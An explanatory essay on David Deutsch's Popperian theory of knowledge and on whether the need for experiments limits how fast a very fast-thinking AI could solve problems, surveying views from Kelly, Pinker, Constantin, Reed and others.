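# David Deutsch's theory of how knowledge grows, and whether experiments limit how fast AI can solve problems

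## How knowledge grows, according to Popper and Deutsch

According to David Deutsch's theory of knowledge, people come to understand the world by guessing explanations and then looking for what is wrong with them. People cite the theory in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because it bears on whether a mind that thought a million times faster than ours could solve problems a million times faster. Some of Deutsch's readers think it could not, because it would still have to wait for experiments. Whether that follows depends on how large a role the theory gives experiments, which is smaller than many summaries suggest.

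Deutsch is a physicist at Oxford who did much to found the theory of quantum computing. He set out his view of knowledge for general readers in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), then returned to it in a talk, *A new way to explain explanation* (2009), in *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and in a technical paper, *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016). He took the core of this view from Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, who was answering a puzzle that was then about two centuries old.

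### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what justifies our expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen every morning on record, but we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow it won't. We could add the premise that the future will resemble the past, but Hume pointed out that logic doesn't establish this premise either, and that defending it by saying it has always held so far assumes what we are trying to justify. Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction, and the lack of a justification for it the problem of induction.

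Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem with a chicken, an example Deutsch takes up in his 1997 book. The chicken sees the farmer bring food every day and predicts that this will continue, until the day the farmer wrings its neck. The example is usually taken to show that repetition proves nothing. Deutsch thinks this concedes too much, because it assumes that the chicken could derive a prediction from the repetitions at all. Suppose the farmer starts to bring extra food. A chicken that thinks the farmer is its friend will expect an even better life, while one that suspects he is fattening it up will expect to be slaughtered. They have seen the same things but predict different outcomes because each already had a different explanation of the farmer's behavior. Deutsch makes the same point with calendars. Before 2000, he had seen thousands of dates whose year began with 19 and none whose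 year began with 20, but he still expected the change to 20 because he knew how calendars work.

Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no justification, and denied that science needs one. A scientist, on his account, begins with a problem, guesses a theory that would solve it, and then tries to refute the guess. Refutation runs on ordinary deductive logic. If a theory implies that a planet will be in a certain place tonight, and the planet is somewhere else, then something is false, either in the theory or in the assumptions behind the observation. If the planet turns up in the right place, nothing follows about the truth of the theory, since false theories can have true consequences too. Popper later abbreviated the cycle like this:

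P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Here P₁ is the initial problem, TT a tentative theory, EE error elimination, and P₂ the new problem that the surviving theory raises.

Deutsch divides the same cycle into five stages: a problem, conjectured solutions, criticism (which in science includes experimental tests), the replacement of the old theory, and a new problem. He adds that hardly anyone completes them in order. A researcher whose criticisms can't decide between two rival theories may invent a new kind of criticism, make the theories more precise so that they disagree about more, or go back and restate the problem. Each of these is a smaller problem with its own stages.

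The cycle need not start from data either. People had watched clouds for at least as long as they had watched planets, and farmers and sailors had far better reasons to care about clouds. Yet astronomy, not meteorology, led the way into modern science. Deutsch's explanation is that clouds puzzled nobody, since common sense already explained their movements by unpredictable winds, whereas some people thought that the existing accounts of the planets could and should be better. These people had a conflict between ideas, which is what Deutsch means by a problem.

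Popper held that a theory does not become more probable by surviving tests, even a hundred hard ones. One reason is that any finite set of results fits an unlimited number of theories that disagree about the next case. Deutsch imagines an ancient Greek astronomer who explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, but dislikes the implication that distant lands have their summer in his winter. The astronomer could switch to a theory on which the seasons follow the tilt within the known world and fall in the same months everywhere else. Every observation that any Greek had made fits both theories, so those observations cannot favour the original. The objection to the new theory is that it discards the mechanism without replacing it.

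Popper also argued that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is, because it can be wrong in more ways. "It will rain at some point this year" is more probable than "it will rain here at noon on Friday", but much less informative. Scientists who wanted high probabilities above all would therefore do best to claim almost nothing about the world. Popper called a theory's record under severe tests its "corroboration", but he meant this as a report on past performance, with no promise about the future.

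Deutsch is stricter still, holding in the 2016 paper that results consistent with a theory do not support it at all, because they are only further facts for it to explain. Their only use in solving a problem is to raise difficulties for rival theories. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, reject this outright. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* found its treatment of twentieth-century philosophy close to caricature, and few present-day defenders of induction would accept Deutsch's picture of them as merely extrapolating from repeated observations.

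### Explanations that are hard to vary

Popper's logic of testing is mostly about predictions. Deutsch puts explanation at the centre, by which he means a statement of what is there, what it does, and how and why. He compares the scientist to someone watching a magician. After enough shows, a spectator can perfectly predict that the ball will vanish from under the cup and that the assistant will walk away unharmed, but still not know how the trick works or whether it would also work with lighted candles.

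In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle, a device that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment we describe to it but explains nothing. If we fed in the design of a spaceship, we might learn that it would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion. We would also have had to invent the design ourselves. With the oracle, we would no longer need laboratories, particle accelerators or test pilots, but we would still have to do all the theorising. Deutsch remarks that we already have such an oracle in the physical world, which yields the result of any experiment we manage to set up. The thought experiment implies that even if every experiment were free and instantaneous, solving a problem would still take as long as it took somebody to think of the explanation.

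Explanations are easy to come by, since every myth contains one. Deutsch's main addition to Popper is a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that each detail is needed and changing it would stop the explanation from accounting for what it is meant to explain. His standard example is the seasons.

In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth and agriculture, negotiates her release, but Persephone must marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. Whenever Persephone is away, Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. The myth explains winter, and it is testable. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once, but Australia has summer during Greece's winter.

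The Greeks' theory was testable and false, but Deutsch thinks its main problem was that its details were arbitrary, rather than that the Greeks never sent an expedition south to test it. A myth could explain winter equally well without a marriage contract, or with some other magic in place of the seed. Deutsch invents a variant in which Persephone escapes from Hades and returns every spring for revenge, cooling his caverns with spring air and driving the hot air up to the surface, where it makes summer. This fits the same observations as the original, though it is in many ways its opposite. Norse mythology had a third version, in which the god Freyr fights an endless war against cold and darkness. If a traveller had told the Athenians that Australia has summer during their winter, a defender of the myth could have replied that Demeter, when sad, banishes warmth from her surroundings and that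 it has to go somewhere. The Greeks would have changed their theory in response to a refutation and come no closer to understanding the seasons.

Astronomers explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis relative to the plane of its orbit. The axis keeps pointing in the same direction while the planet travels round the sun, so the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Sunlight then strikes it more steeply than it strikes the southern hemisphere and delivers more heat to each square metre. Half a year later the positions are reversed. We can check the parts of this explanation without referring to seasons. Surfaces that face a source of heat warm up more than surfaces that slope away from it, a spinning sphere in space keeps its axis pointing the same way, and the same tilt accounts for the changing height of the sun in the sky. The moon could not replace the sun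 in the explanation, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. Deutsch writes that the theory's defenders "would have had nowhere to go" if travellers had found the same seasons in both hemispheres.

The tilt theory also applies far beyond the facts that prompted it. People devised it to explain the sun's changing elevation. Combined with a little knowledge of heat and spinning bodies, it also explains the seasons, and it lets people who have never been near the tropics or the poles work out that the tropics have no seasons and the poles have a midnight sun. Deutsch calls this property reach, and he uses it to explain how people confined to one planet can know about the interiors of stars without relying on induction. He concludes that testability matters only once a theory is a good explanation, because people can test bad explanations forever and learn nothing.

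### Most theories fall without an experiment

Deutsch has argued for decades that ideas can improve without being tested against data, though he is commonly summarized as saying that testing is the only way. His example in *The Fabric of Reality* is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. A clinic could easily test this by giving grass to some volunteers with colds, withholding it from others, and counting the days until they recover. Deutsch thinks that nobody has done so, that probably nobody will, and that this is right. The theory gives no hint of how grass would act on a cold. It explains no more than the medical theories it contradicts, and it adds an assertion that needs explaining. One could also invent endless theories of the same quality, such as two kilograms of grass or one of hay, and no research budget would cover testing them all.

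Deutsch means this as a description of science in general. In 1997 he wrote that "the overwhelming majority of theories" fail because they contain bad explanations, and in 2011 he added that science would be impossible if people could not reject most false theories out of hand. He put it most bluntly in the 2016 paper, where he wrote that experimental testing "is not the primary method of finding fault with theories". He uses "criticism" to mean any attempt to find an error, such as asking whether a theory explains what it claims to explain, working out its consequences, comparing it with its rivals, or looking for a conflict with something else that we understand well. Experiments are an exceptionally powerful form of criticism for theories about the physical world, but they are used late, when few candidates remain.

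Other cases are harder than the grass cure. People brewed beer and baked bread for millennia before anyone knew what yeast was. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it acts on the body. Anyone who strictly demanded a mechanism would have rejected these practices along with the grass cure. Deutsch's partial answer is that every rule of thumb that works has an explanation, whether or not anybody knows it, and that people arrive at such rules with the help of a good deal of background understanding. The chemists who made aspirin knew that a closely related compound brought down fevers. That gave them a reason to try it, which the grass cure lacks, but it was far from an explanation in Deutsch's sense. Rejection by argument is therefore fallible, as Deutsch says all rejection is. It seems likely to be most fallible in fields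 such as medicine, where many things work through mechanisms that are still unknown.

### What it takes to refute a theory

Deutsch wrote the 2016 paper to defend the "many worlds" version of quantum theory, associated with the physicist Hugh Everett, on which every possible result of a measurement actually happens. Critics had charged that no experiment could count against such a theory. To answer them, Deutsch rebuilds the notion of an experimental test from the ground up, with explanations where Popper had mostly predictions. He begins with three marks of a bad explanation:

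- it seems not to account for the things it is meant to explain;
- it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good;
- people could easily adapt it to account for anything at all.

When somebody finds an apparent flaw of this kind, by argument or by experiment, the theory becomes "problematic", which is weaker than "refuted". A theory is refuted, and only tentatively, when it is no longer a good explanation and a rival that explains at least the same things is. An experiment therefore cannot refute a theory that has no good rival. It can only make the theory problematic, which may give somebody a reason to look for an alternative.

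Deutsch defends this view against the objection that it lets scientists ignore failed predictions. He starts from the Duhem–Quine thesis, which says that no prediction comes from one theory alone. It also depends on assumptions about how the apparatus works, what state the experimenters have prepared and where errors might occur. When the prediction fails, logic alone can't show which of these is wrong. In 2011 physicists in Italy timed a beam of neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and found them apparently travelling faster than light, which relativity forbids. On a simple reading of Popper, relativity had failed a test. But nobody came up with a good explanation that involved new laws of physics, and the explanation that held up was a badly attached optical cable. Declaring relativity false in the meantime would not have helped, because merely denying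 an explanation ("gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime") explains nothing.

General relativity and quantum theory are a larger example of the same thing. They contradict each other, so at least one of them is false, but no single rival explains everything that either of them explains. Physicists therefore still expect both theories to predict the next experiment correctly, and Deutsch thinks they are right to.

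On this view, the most important experiments are crucial tests. A crucial test requires at least two good explanations of the same thing that predict different results, so that any outcome counts against all but one of them. Deutsch says that a field is doing very well when it has two good explanations to choose between, and that it usually has one or none. Most of the time, then, scientists can't run a crucial test because nobody has thought of the rival explanations it requires.

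The same reasoning also implies that a theory can be refuted by results it allowed. Suppose theory D predicts that an experiment will always give result *a*₁, while theory E predicts only that any of the possible results may occur. The experimenters run it many times and get *a*₁ every time. E has made no false prediction, but it doesn't explain why the result is always *a*₁, and D does. For Deutsch, this is enough to refute E. If D had not been proposed, the same results would not have counted against E, and there would have been no reason to do the experiment.

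### Can anyone say how hard is "hard to vary"?

Deutsch's theory depends heavily on judging whether an explanation is good, and critics complain that he gives no way to measure this. The physicist Sean Carroll, who sides with Deutsch on quantum theory but not on this, calls the idea of a best explanation "a little bit fuzzy" in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an interview for his podcast. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a Substack essay, is harsher. It argues that no procedure or measurement settles whether a given detail contributes anything to an explanation. On this view, "hard to vary" means only "I can't see how to change it without breaking it", which is a fact about the limits of somebody's imagination.

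Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, puts the worry more carefully by returning to theories D and E. E says that every possible result will happen, so it says that *a*₁ will happen. Deutsch holds that E still does not explain *a*₁, because it does not account for it. Bradley finds no reason why E fails to account for *a*₁, only two phrases that define each other. The last item on Deutsch's list, which Bradley sets aside, may supply a reason: E would have fitted any other run of results equally well, much as the Persephone myth would have fitted any pattern of seasons. But whether a theory is "easily adapted" is again a matter of judgement, so this reply removes the circularity without providing a measure.

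Simple explanations are often hard to vary, but not always. In the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch*, about his 2009 talk, one commenter concluded that "hard to vary" just means "lacking unnecessary details", which would make it a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Another replied that "everyone just acts in his own interest" and "everyone is really an altruist" both lack unnecessary details, yet each can fit any behaviour. Deutsch says the same of the explanation "Demeter did it".

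Deutsch responds that the demand for precision is misplaced. In the 2016 paper he argues that exact rules are necessary only for a method that is supposed to give theories authority, by certifying them as true or probable. If two scientists applied vague rules to the same results and reached opposite verdicts, the verdicts could not both carry authority. Such disagreement is acceptable in a method for finding mistakes. The two scientists will pursue different research projects, and one project may turn up something that both regard as a problem. Deutsch goes further in the interview with Carroll, who asked whether "explanatory universality", the ability Deutsch credits to people to understand anything that can be understood, has a definition as rigorous as the ones in the theory of computation. Deutsch said an exact definition is impossible, because people can always invent new modes of explanation.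 Darwin introduced one when he explained species without predicting which would come next. Deutsch compared the situation to mathematics, where no formal system captures every truth.

This answers the call for a formula fairly well, since juries, editors and engineers all tell better arguments from worse without one. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion in the Substack essay. An outsider can't easily tell whether someone dismissed a theory because it was easy to vary or because they misunderstood it. Deutsch's remedy for such disputes is more research, which for a theory about the physical world will often mean an experiment. The number of experiments a thinker can do without therefore depends a good deal on how well that thinker judges explanations, which thinking fast doesn't guarantee.

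## The argument that experiments set the pace of problem-solving

A thinker who follows Deutsch can throw out most guesses by argument, but not all of them. When two good explanations of the same physical thing survive every argument, somebody has to set up an experiment and see what happens, and that takes time. Some people who admire the theory have turned this into an argument about how much a very fast AI could achieve:

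1. Knowledge of the world grows only by conjecture and criticism.
2. Criticism of theories about the physical world sooner or later requires experimental tests.
3. Tests take time that faster thinking cannot shorten.
4. So the rate of testing limits the rate of problem-solving, however fast the thinker.

People usually use the argument against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design successively better AIs until machines have done within months or days what would have taken people centuries. If the argument is sound, an AI that thought a million times faster than a person might spend nearly all its time waiting for experimental results.

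### How much of this is Deutsch's own view

Deutsch accepts the first two premises. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 interview with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, he qualified the idea that science is testable knowledge by saying that a typical theory's testable predictions are only a small part of what we learn from it about the world.

Deutsch has also drawn a version of this conclusion. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a December 2023 conversation hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, he remarked that a universal computer can run any program but comes with almost no knowledge built in. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that nobody can deduce such knowledge from the positions of all the particles in the universe. He said people have to explore the world at whatever speed it allows, for example by running randomised trials to test whether a treatment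 works, and concluded that knowledge would be the "rate limiting step" for any runaway AI. Deutsch agreed and called the runaway part of the story one of its least plausible parts. He said people expect AI to run away because they imagine it improving its own hardware, but that would require science, and "these experiments can't be done instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks".

That is a narrower claim than the fourth step of the argument. "Not instantaneously" rules out an overnight explosion but is compatible with progress many times faster than ours. Deutsch drew the distinction himself in 2025, in the *David Deutsch* episode of the podcast Strange Loop. One of the hosts had suggested that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Deutsch means a program that creates explanations as people do, might get through decades of thinking in seconds. Deutsch accepted that faster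 hardware would mean faster progress. He said that an astronomer who has to put up a satellite and wait three years for the data would still wait three years, but a pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would do ten times as much thinking. He was also unwilling to treat speed as an advantage unique to machines. He had said in the *David Deutsch* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

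Deutsch believes that experiments limit how quickly a fast thinker can solve some problems, but not others. The claim that they limit problem-solving in general comes from his readers, who disagree about it.

### An argument between two Popperians

Richard Meadows, a writer influenced by Deutsch, published *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* on his blog Deep Dish in 2025. A "doomer" expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. One of the essay's smaller points was that even an AI whose thoughts moved at a good fraction of the speed of light would have to test its theories against physical reality. Meadows hoped this might give people enough time to start talking to it.

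Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who work in machine learning and host the podcast Increments, invited Meadows on to discuss the essay. He printed part of the conversation in a follow-up, *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. Masrani argued that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon. For example, there are several proposed explanations of why we sleep, but none is settled. Masrani said an AGI could simulate hypotheses about sleep very quickly, but so could people with computers. Either would then have to recruit participants, build apparatus, mine the raw materials for it and move shipping containers across oceans, and the speed of their thoughts would no longer make a difference.

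Chugg agreed about the experiments. He thinks of them in terms of thermodynamics, and believes that physical constraints on how systems operate, and on the experiments they must run to learn more detailed truths, will always be the ultimate bottleneck. But he rejected the comparison between an AGI and a person with a laptop. People have handed over very little of their creative thinking to computers, he said, and still do most of it "at the speed of meat". He asked Masrani to imagine a copy of the Earth where everyone's brain was made of silicon and ran at close to light speed, and suggested that the two societies would quickly diverge. Masrani agreed, but still thought the step from a person with a computer to an AGI was a small one.

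This concession matters more than either of them recognized. The silicon Earth would have the same cells, oceans and shipping containers as ours. If experiments set the pace of problem-solving in general, its inhabitants would have to wait for the same results as we do, and the two societies would stay roughly level in science and technology. Anyone who expects the silicon Earth to pull far ahead must think that much of progress is limited by thinking rather than by experiments.

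The sleep example doesn't clearly favour Masrani either. Researchers have been keeping animals and people awake in laboratories since the 1890s, so the field has many results, but it lacks an explanation that accounts for them and is better than its rivals. Finding one may take new experiments or just more thought about the old ones, and nobody can be sure which in advance.

Meadows sided with Chugg. He became more doubtful that testing would hold an AGI back to anything like human speed, and moved slightly back towards the doomers as a result. He reasoned from Deutsch's theory that if most of the work lies in guessing explanations and criticizing them, a "good Popperian" should expect the most valuable part of science to happen through thinking, away from experiments. An AGI that had absorbed every book ever written could think productively for a very long time before it needed to test its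 ideas against the physical world again.

Deutsch argues that theories fail mostly through argument and only occasionally through experiment, which supports Meadows here. But this doesn't establish how long the productive stretch would last, because a fast thinker also gets sooner to the questions that arguments can't settle. An AGI would be stuck almost at once if those questions come up every few days of human thought, but it could accomplish a great deal first if they come up once in a century of human thought.

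### Reaching the limit without Popper

Meadows also assumes that the books contain enough to think about. Sarah Constantin disagrees in *Rethinking AI*. The essay mostly retracts her 2023 argument that machine learning lacked some ingredient of real intelligence, and she now expects the industry to build minds as fully intelligent as ours, sooner or later. But she still claims that mastery of the physical world has to come through interaction with it. She thinks papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much of what an inventor needs for an AI to read them all and produce something that works first time. She offered to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without some test *in vitro*, on cells or molecules outside a living body, before the animal tests. Constantin might win this bet even if an AI's predictions became excellent, because regulators expect laboratory evidence before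 anyone gives a new drug to people. And a drug developer could keep the *in vitro* step while cutting the number of compounds it tests that way from thousands to a handful.

The best-known version of the argument dates from late 2008, when Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he quoted a scenario in which a new superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds) works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives by courier proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly replied that very little would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and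 thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. An AI could simulate a cell at high speed, he said, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, which metabolise no faster than before. Kelly did expect AI to speed up science significantly, but not to make discoveries instant.

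Kelly reaches a conclusion similar to Deutsch's, but for reasons that Deutsch rejects. He wrote that experiments yield the "tons and tons of data" needed to form a correct hypothesis, and later repeated the point in *The Thinkism Fallacy*. In this view the hypothesis comes from the data, which is very close to the induction that Popper set out to replace. A thinker with no new data would have nothing to work on if theories came from data, but if theories are guesses, the thinker can keep inventing and criticising them.

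Deutsch's remark to Pinker concerned hardware, but much of the recent discussion of an explosion is about software. AI companies are trying to automate AI research, and expect the resulting systems to become good at everything else. Based on how present AI systems learn, Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this won't happen, at least not quickly, because nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of those problems to practise on. Programming is a special case, because the code on the internet is a record of the task itself. For most other work, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. No public archive shows, step by step, how people close a round of investment or negotiate with a militia. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games.

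Reed considers two ways round this. One is to build systems that learn more from each example, which doesn't help where there are none. The other is to simulate the missing practice. Reed objects that an AI confined to a datacentre could not tell whether success in the simulation was success at the real task. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair real software, the software's maintainers would reject nearly half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. Some of the necessary information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until the customers choose. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated AI would appear to approach superintelligence while only getting better at its own tests.

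Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess and does not think superintelligence is impossible. The argument also depends on AI continuing to learn skills mainly by practicing on many similar cases. An AI that could learn on the job as people do might need little practice beforehand. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which method of learning on the job worked best. That seems right, but this need would limit the development of such an AI more than its speed once it existed.

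### Waiting that is not testing

Several of these examples combine the delay of testing an idea with the delay of making or transporting things. Masrani's shipping containers carry equipment for an experiment, but they would take just as long to carry the finished product. Pinker made a similar point before his conversation with Deutsch. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that people acquire knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster and faster is no substitute. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip to run on. Making the chip still requires materials from around the world and factories with airlocks, filters and power stations. Most of this delay would remain even if the AI knew for certain that its design was correct.

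The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his dialogue with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, she summarised his view as two delays. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to wait for the systems to fail in real situations, and members of the public may not want to be test subjects. The first delay is a wait for tests, but the second is a matter of consent, which a change in the law or in public opinion could lengthen or shorten without anyone learning anything about cars.

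Manufacturing, freight and the need for permission may well slow AI down more than experiments do. But these delays are not evidence for or against Popper's theory of knowledge, and they can't support an argument that starts from that theory.

### How many tests does a problem need?

The third premise, that fast thinking can't shorten a test, is nearly true of any single test once somebody has designed it. A three-year observation takes three years however fast anyone thinks. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the rate at which people solve problems depends both on how many tests they complete in a year and on how many tests each solution takes. The rate of testing would fix the rate of problem-solving if the number of tests per solution stayed the same, but a better thinker might need fewer.

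*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimental work: do each experiment faster, do it more efficiently, do many in parallel, and choose more useful ones. Robots were already running large numbers of chemical or biological tests in parallel. Choosing useful experiments depends most on the thinker, and the essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. To show how much a suitable mind can extract from very little, it cites a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait six pixels wide and seven high. It also argues that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, although the first recorded flight was in 1783.

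Neither example comes close to establishing the ratio of ten to a thousand. People recognise Napoleon from a few dozen pixels because they have seen him before, often in the same pose, and because the human brain is exceptionally good at recognising faces. An AI facing an unfamiliar disease would have neither advantage. And although a balloon could have flown in antiquity, somebody would still have had to build one and see whether it rose. Still, the essay identifies a real gap in the argument. None of the four steps establishes that the number of tests per problem is fixed, and Deutsch's theory gives a reason to think it isn't, because a researcher who has thought of the right rival explanations can learn more from one crucial test than from a hundred experiments done without them.

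### Only source, necessary step or bottleneck

The phrase "AI will still need experiments" can stand for at least three claims:

- Experiments are the only source of knowledge.
- Solving a problem about the physical world requires an experiment at some point.
- Experiments are the bottleneck, the slow step that in practice sets the speed of the whole.

Deutsch rejects the claim that experiments are the only source of knowledge. He told Harris that the idea that knowledge comes to us through the senses is "completely false", though he thought it had once been a useful defence against the authority of tradition. Mathematics and philosophy make progress without experiments. Kelly comes closest to claiming that experiments are the only source when he suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science.

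Deutsch's theory does imply that physical problems require an experiment at some point, though the observation that decides between two good explanations is sometimes already on record. An astronomer with a new theory can check it against decades of old records before asking for telescope time, and a fast reader could do so in an afternoon. When no existing record will do, somebody has to make a new observation. Constantin's bet about drugs and Meadows's remark about contact with reality are both claims that an experiment is needed at some point, and they are compatible with an AI that thinks for the equivalent of centuries between tests.

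Showing that experiments are the bottleneck takes much more than a theory of knowledge. Whether they are depends on how long a field's tests take, how many must wait for the results of earlier ones, and how much of the researchers' time now goes on thinking. These factors vary enormously between fields. Deutsch's mathematician has no tests to wait for, programmers' tests may take seconds, chemists' tests may take an afternoon, and Deutsch's astronomer has one that takes three years.

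Even within a single field, people can disagree about which tests a problem requires. Kelly thought that ending death from old age would take many generations of experiments on living organisms, because scientists would first have to understand how cells age. *Think Twice* answers that they might not need to, since repairing the damage faster than it builds up could be enough. That approach would require different experiments, and somebody would have to think of it first. But testing whether the repairs lengthened human lives would still take decades, unless researchers found an earlier sign that reliably predicted lifespan, and showing that the sign was reliable would take long studies.

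## Deutsch's own view of what machines can and cannot do

Deutsch agrees that a fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for experiments, but he thinks present AI falls short because it can't make the guesses that the experiments would test. He also thinks that a machine that could make them would be a person, able to understand exactly what other people can.

### The dark matter program

He argued the first point in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay in *Aeon Magazine*, by comparing two programs. One converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its programmers know which outputs are right, so they can write down what the program must do and check that it does it. The other has to come up with a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from the motions of galaxies. If its programmers specified the job in the same way, by listing the acceptable explanations,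 they would have had to think of the explanations themselves, and the program would create nothing. They need an algorithm that creates explanations, and nobody knows how to write one.

Deutsch doesn't think evolutionary algorithms get round this. These algorithms make random changes to a population of programs, keep the ones that score best, and repeat. But something has to score the programs, and if the aim is to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge takes the program for a person, the judge needs the same ability that the programmers are trying to produce.

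In the essay, he wrote that the search for AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. He compared the field to behaviourism, the school of psychology that described minds purely by how they respond to stimuli and rewards. He wrote that psychologists had largely abandoned behaviourism, while computer scientists still hoped to build human-like minds using much the same approach.

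In *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum thread about the essay, one commenter objected that nobody needs a human judge for theories of dark matter, because a program could generate hypotheses, work out their implications and compare them with existing data, all inside a computer. This is a good objection for some kinds of problem, because people can often check an answer without having had any idea what it would be. The clearest case is a mathematical proof, since programmers can ask for a valid proof of a statement without knowing the proof.

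Keeping every theory that fits the data works less well for explanations. Any number of bad theories would fit the data on dark matter, just as any number of variants of the Persephone myth fitted what the Greeks knew about winter. To pick out the good theories, a program would have to judge which were hard to vary, and Deutsch himself says that nobody can reduce that judgement to exact rules. But this doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn to make the judgement, since people learn to make it without exact rules.

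### Why a fixed goal is a handicap

Deutsch returned to the subject in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, his chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. Much of it is about chess. Any position has a finite tree of possible continuations, which a chess program searches for a branch that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing designed the first one in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to reach the goal.

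A person playing chess can choose the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, try to win with an amusing arrangement of pieces, or give up and invent a new game. A chess program can't have these ideas, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

In Deutsch's account, knowledge starts with problems, which somebody has to find and may have to restate along the way. He therefore regards goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and improves while thinking. Programmers who fix a program's goal in advance take this ability away from it, so he concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to give up the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He thinks creating an AGI would be more like raising a child, and that making one that had no choice but to play chess would be as immoral as raising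 a child to be incapable of anything else.

But a process with a fixed goal can produce a thinker that has no fixed goal. Natural selection favours whatever gets more copies of a gene into later generations, and it produced people, some of whom choose celibacy. One of the LessWrong commenters called evolution the one case where blind selection had produced something that could pass the Turing test, without aiming to. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning anywhere, and his main objection to repeating it in a simulation is that nobody knows how to do so without causing vast suffering. So his chess example shows that a program can be good at something because its designers narrowed its options, but not that training against a fixed measure always leaves a program unable to think of anything else.

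### Where guesses come from

In the same essay, Deutsch gives a separate reason why Bayesian updating can't be the whole of intelligence. In his example, someone in prehistory watches an elder make a fire. The elder cuts a groove in some wood, then gathers dry kindling to put in it. To make a fire elsewhere, with different wood, the learner must understand what each action is for. The learner can't see an action's purpose and has to guess it. Deutsch says that Bayesian updating "cannot generate novel guesses about the purpose of an action" and can at best choose among existing ones.

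The formula for updating makes this easier to see:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Here P(*h*) is the learner's credence in a hypothesis *h* before seeing evidence *e*, P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of the evidence if *h* is true, P(*e*) is its overall probability, and the left-hand side is the new credence. Suppose the learner has thought of two purposes for the groove, decoration and a mark of ownership, and gives each a credence of one half. Watching more fires might shift the credences to 0.9 and 0.1, but it will never add "the groove holds the kindling" to the list, because somebody has to think of that first.

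One reply is that a computer can supply the list. A LessWrong commenter wrote that "creativity is just search", guided by experience with similar problems. The commenter gave the example of chess grandmasters, who seem to rely more on memory than beginners do. Another commenter answered that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. A third compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms.

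If the search is blind, the number of possible hypotheses supports the sceptics. A hypothesis that takes 300 binary digits to write down, about as many as a computer uses to store half a line of text, is one of 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Deutsch also describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust. Unlike the commenter, he holds that the search has no predetermined objective, because the searcher keeps revising what counts as success.

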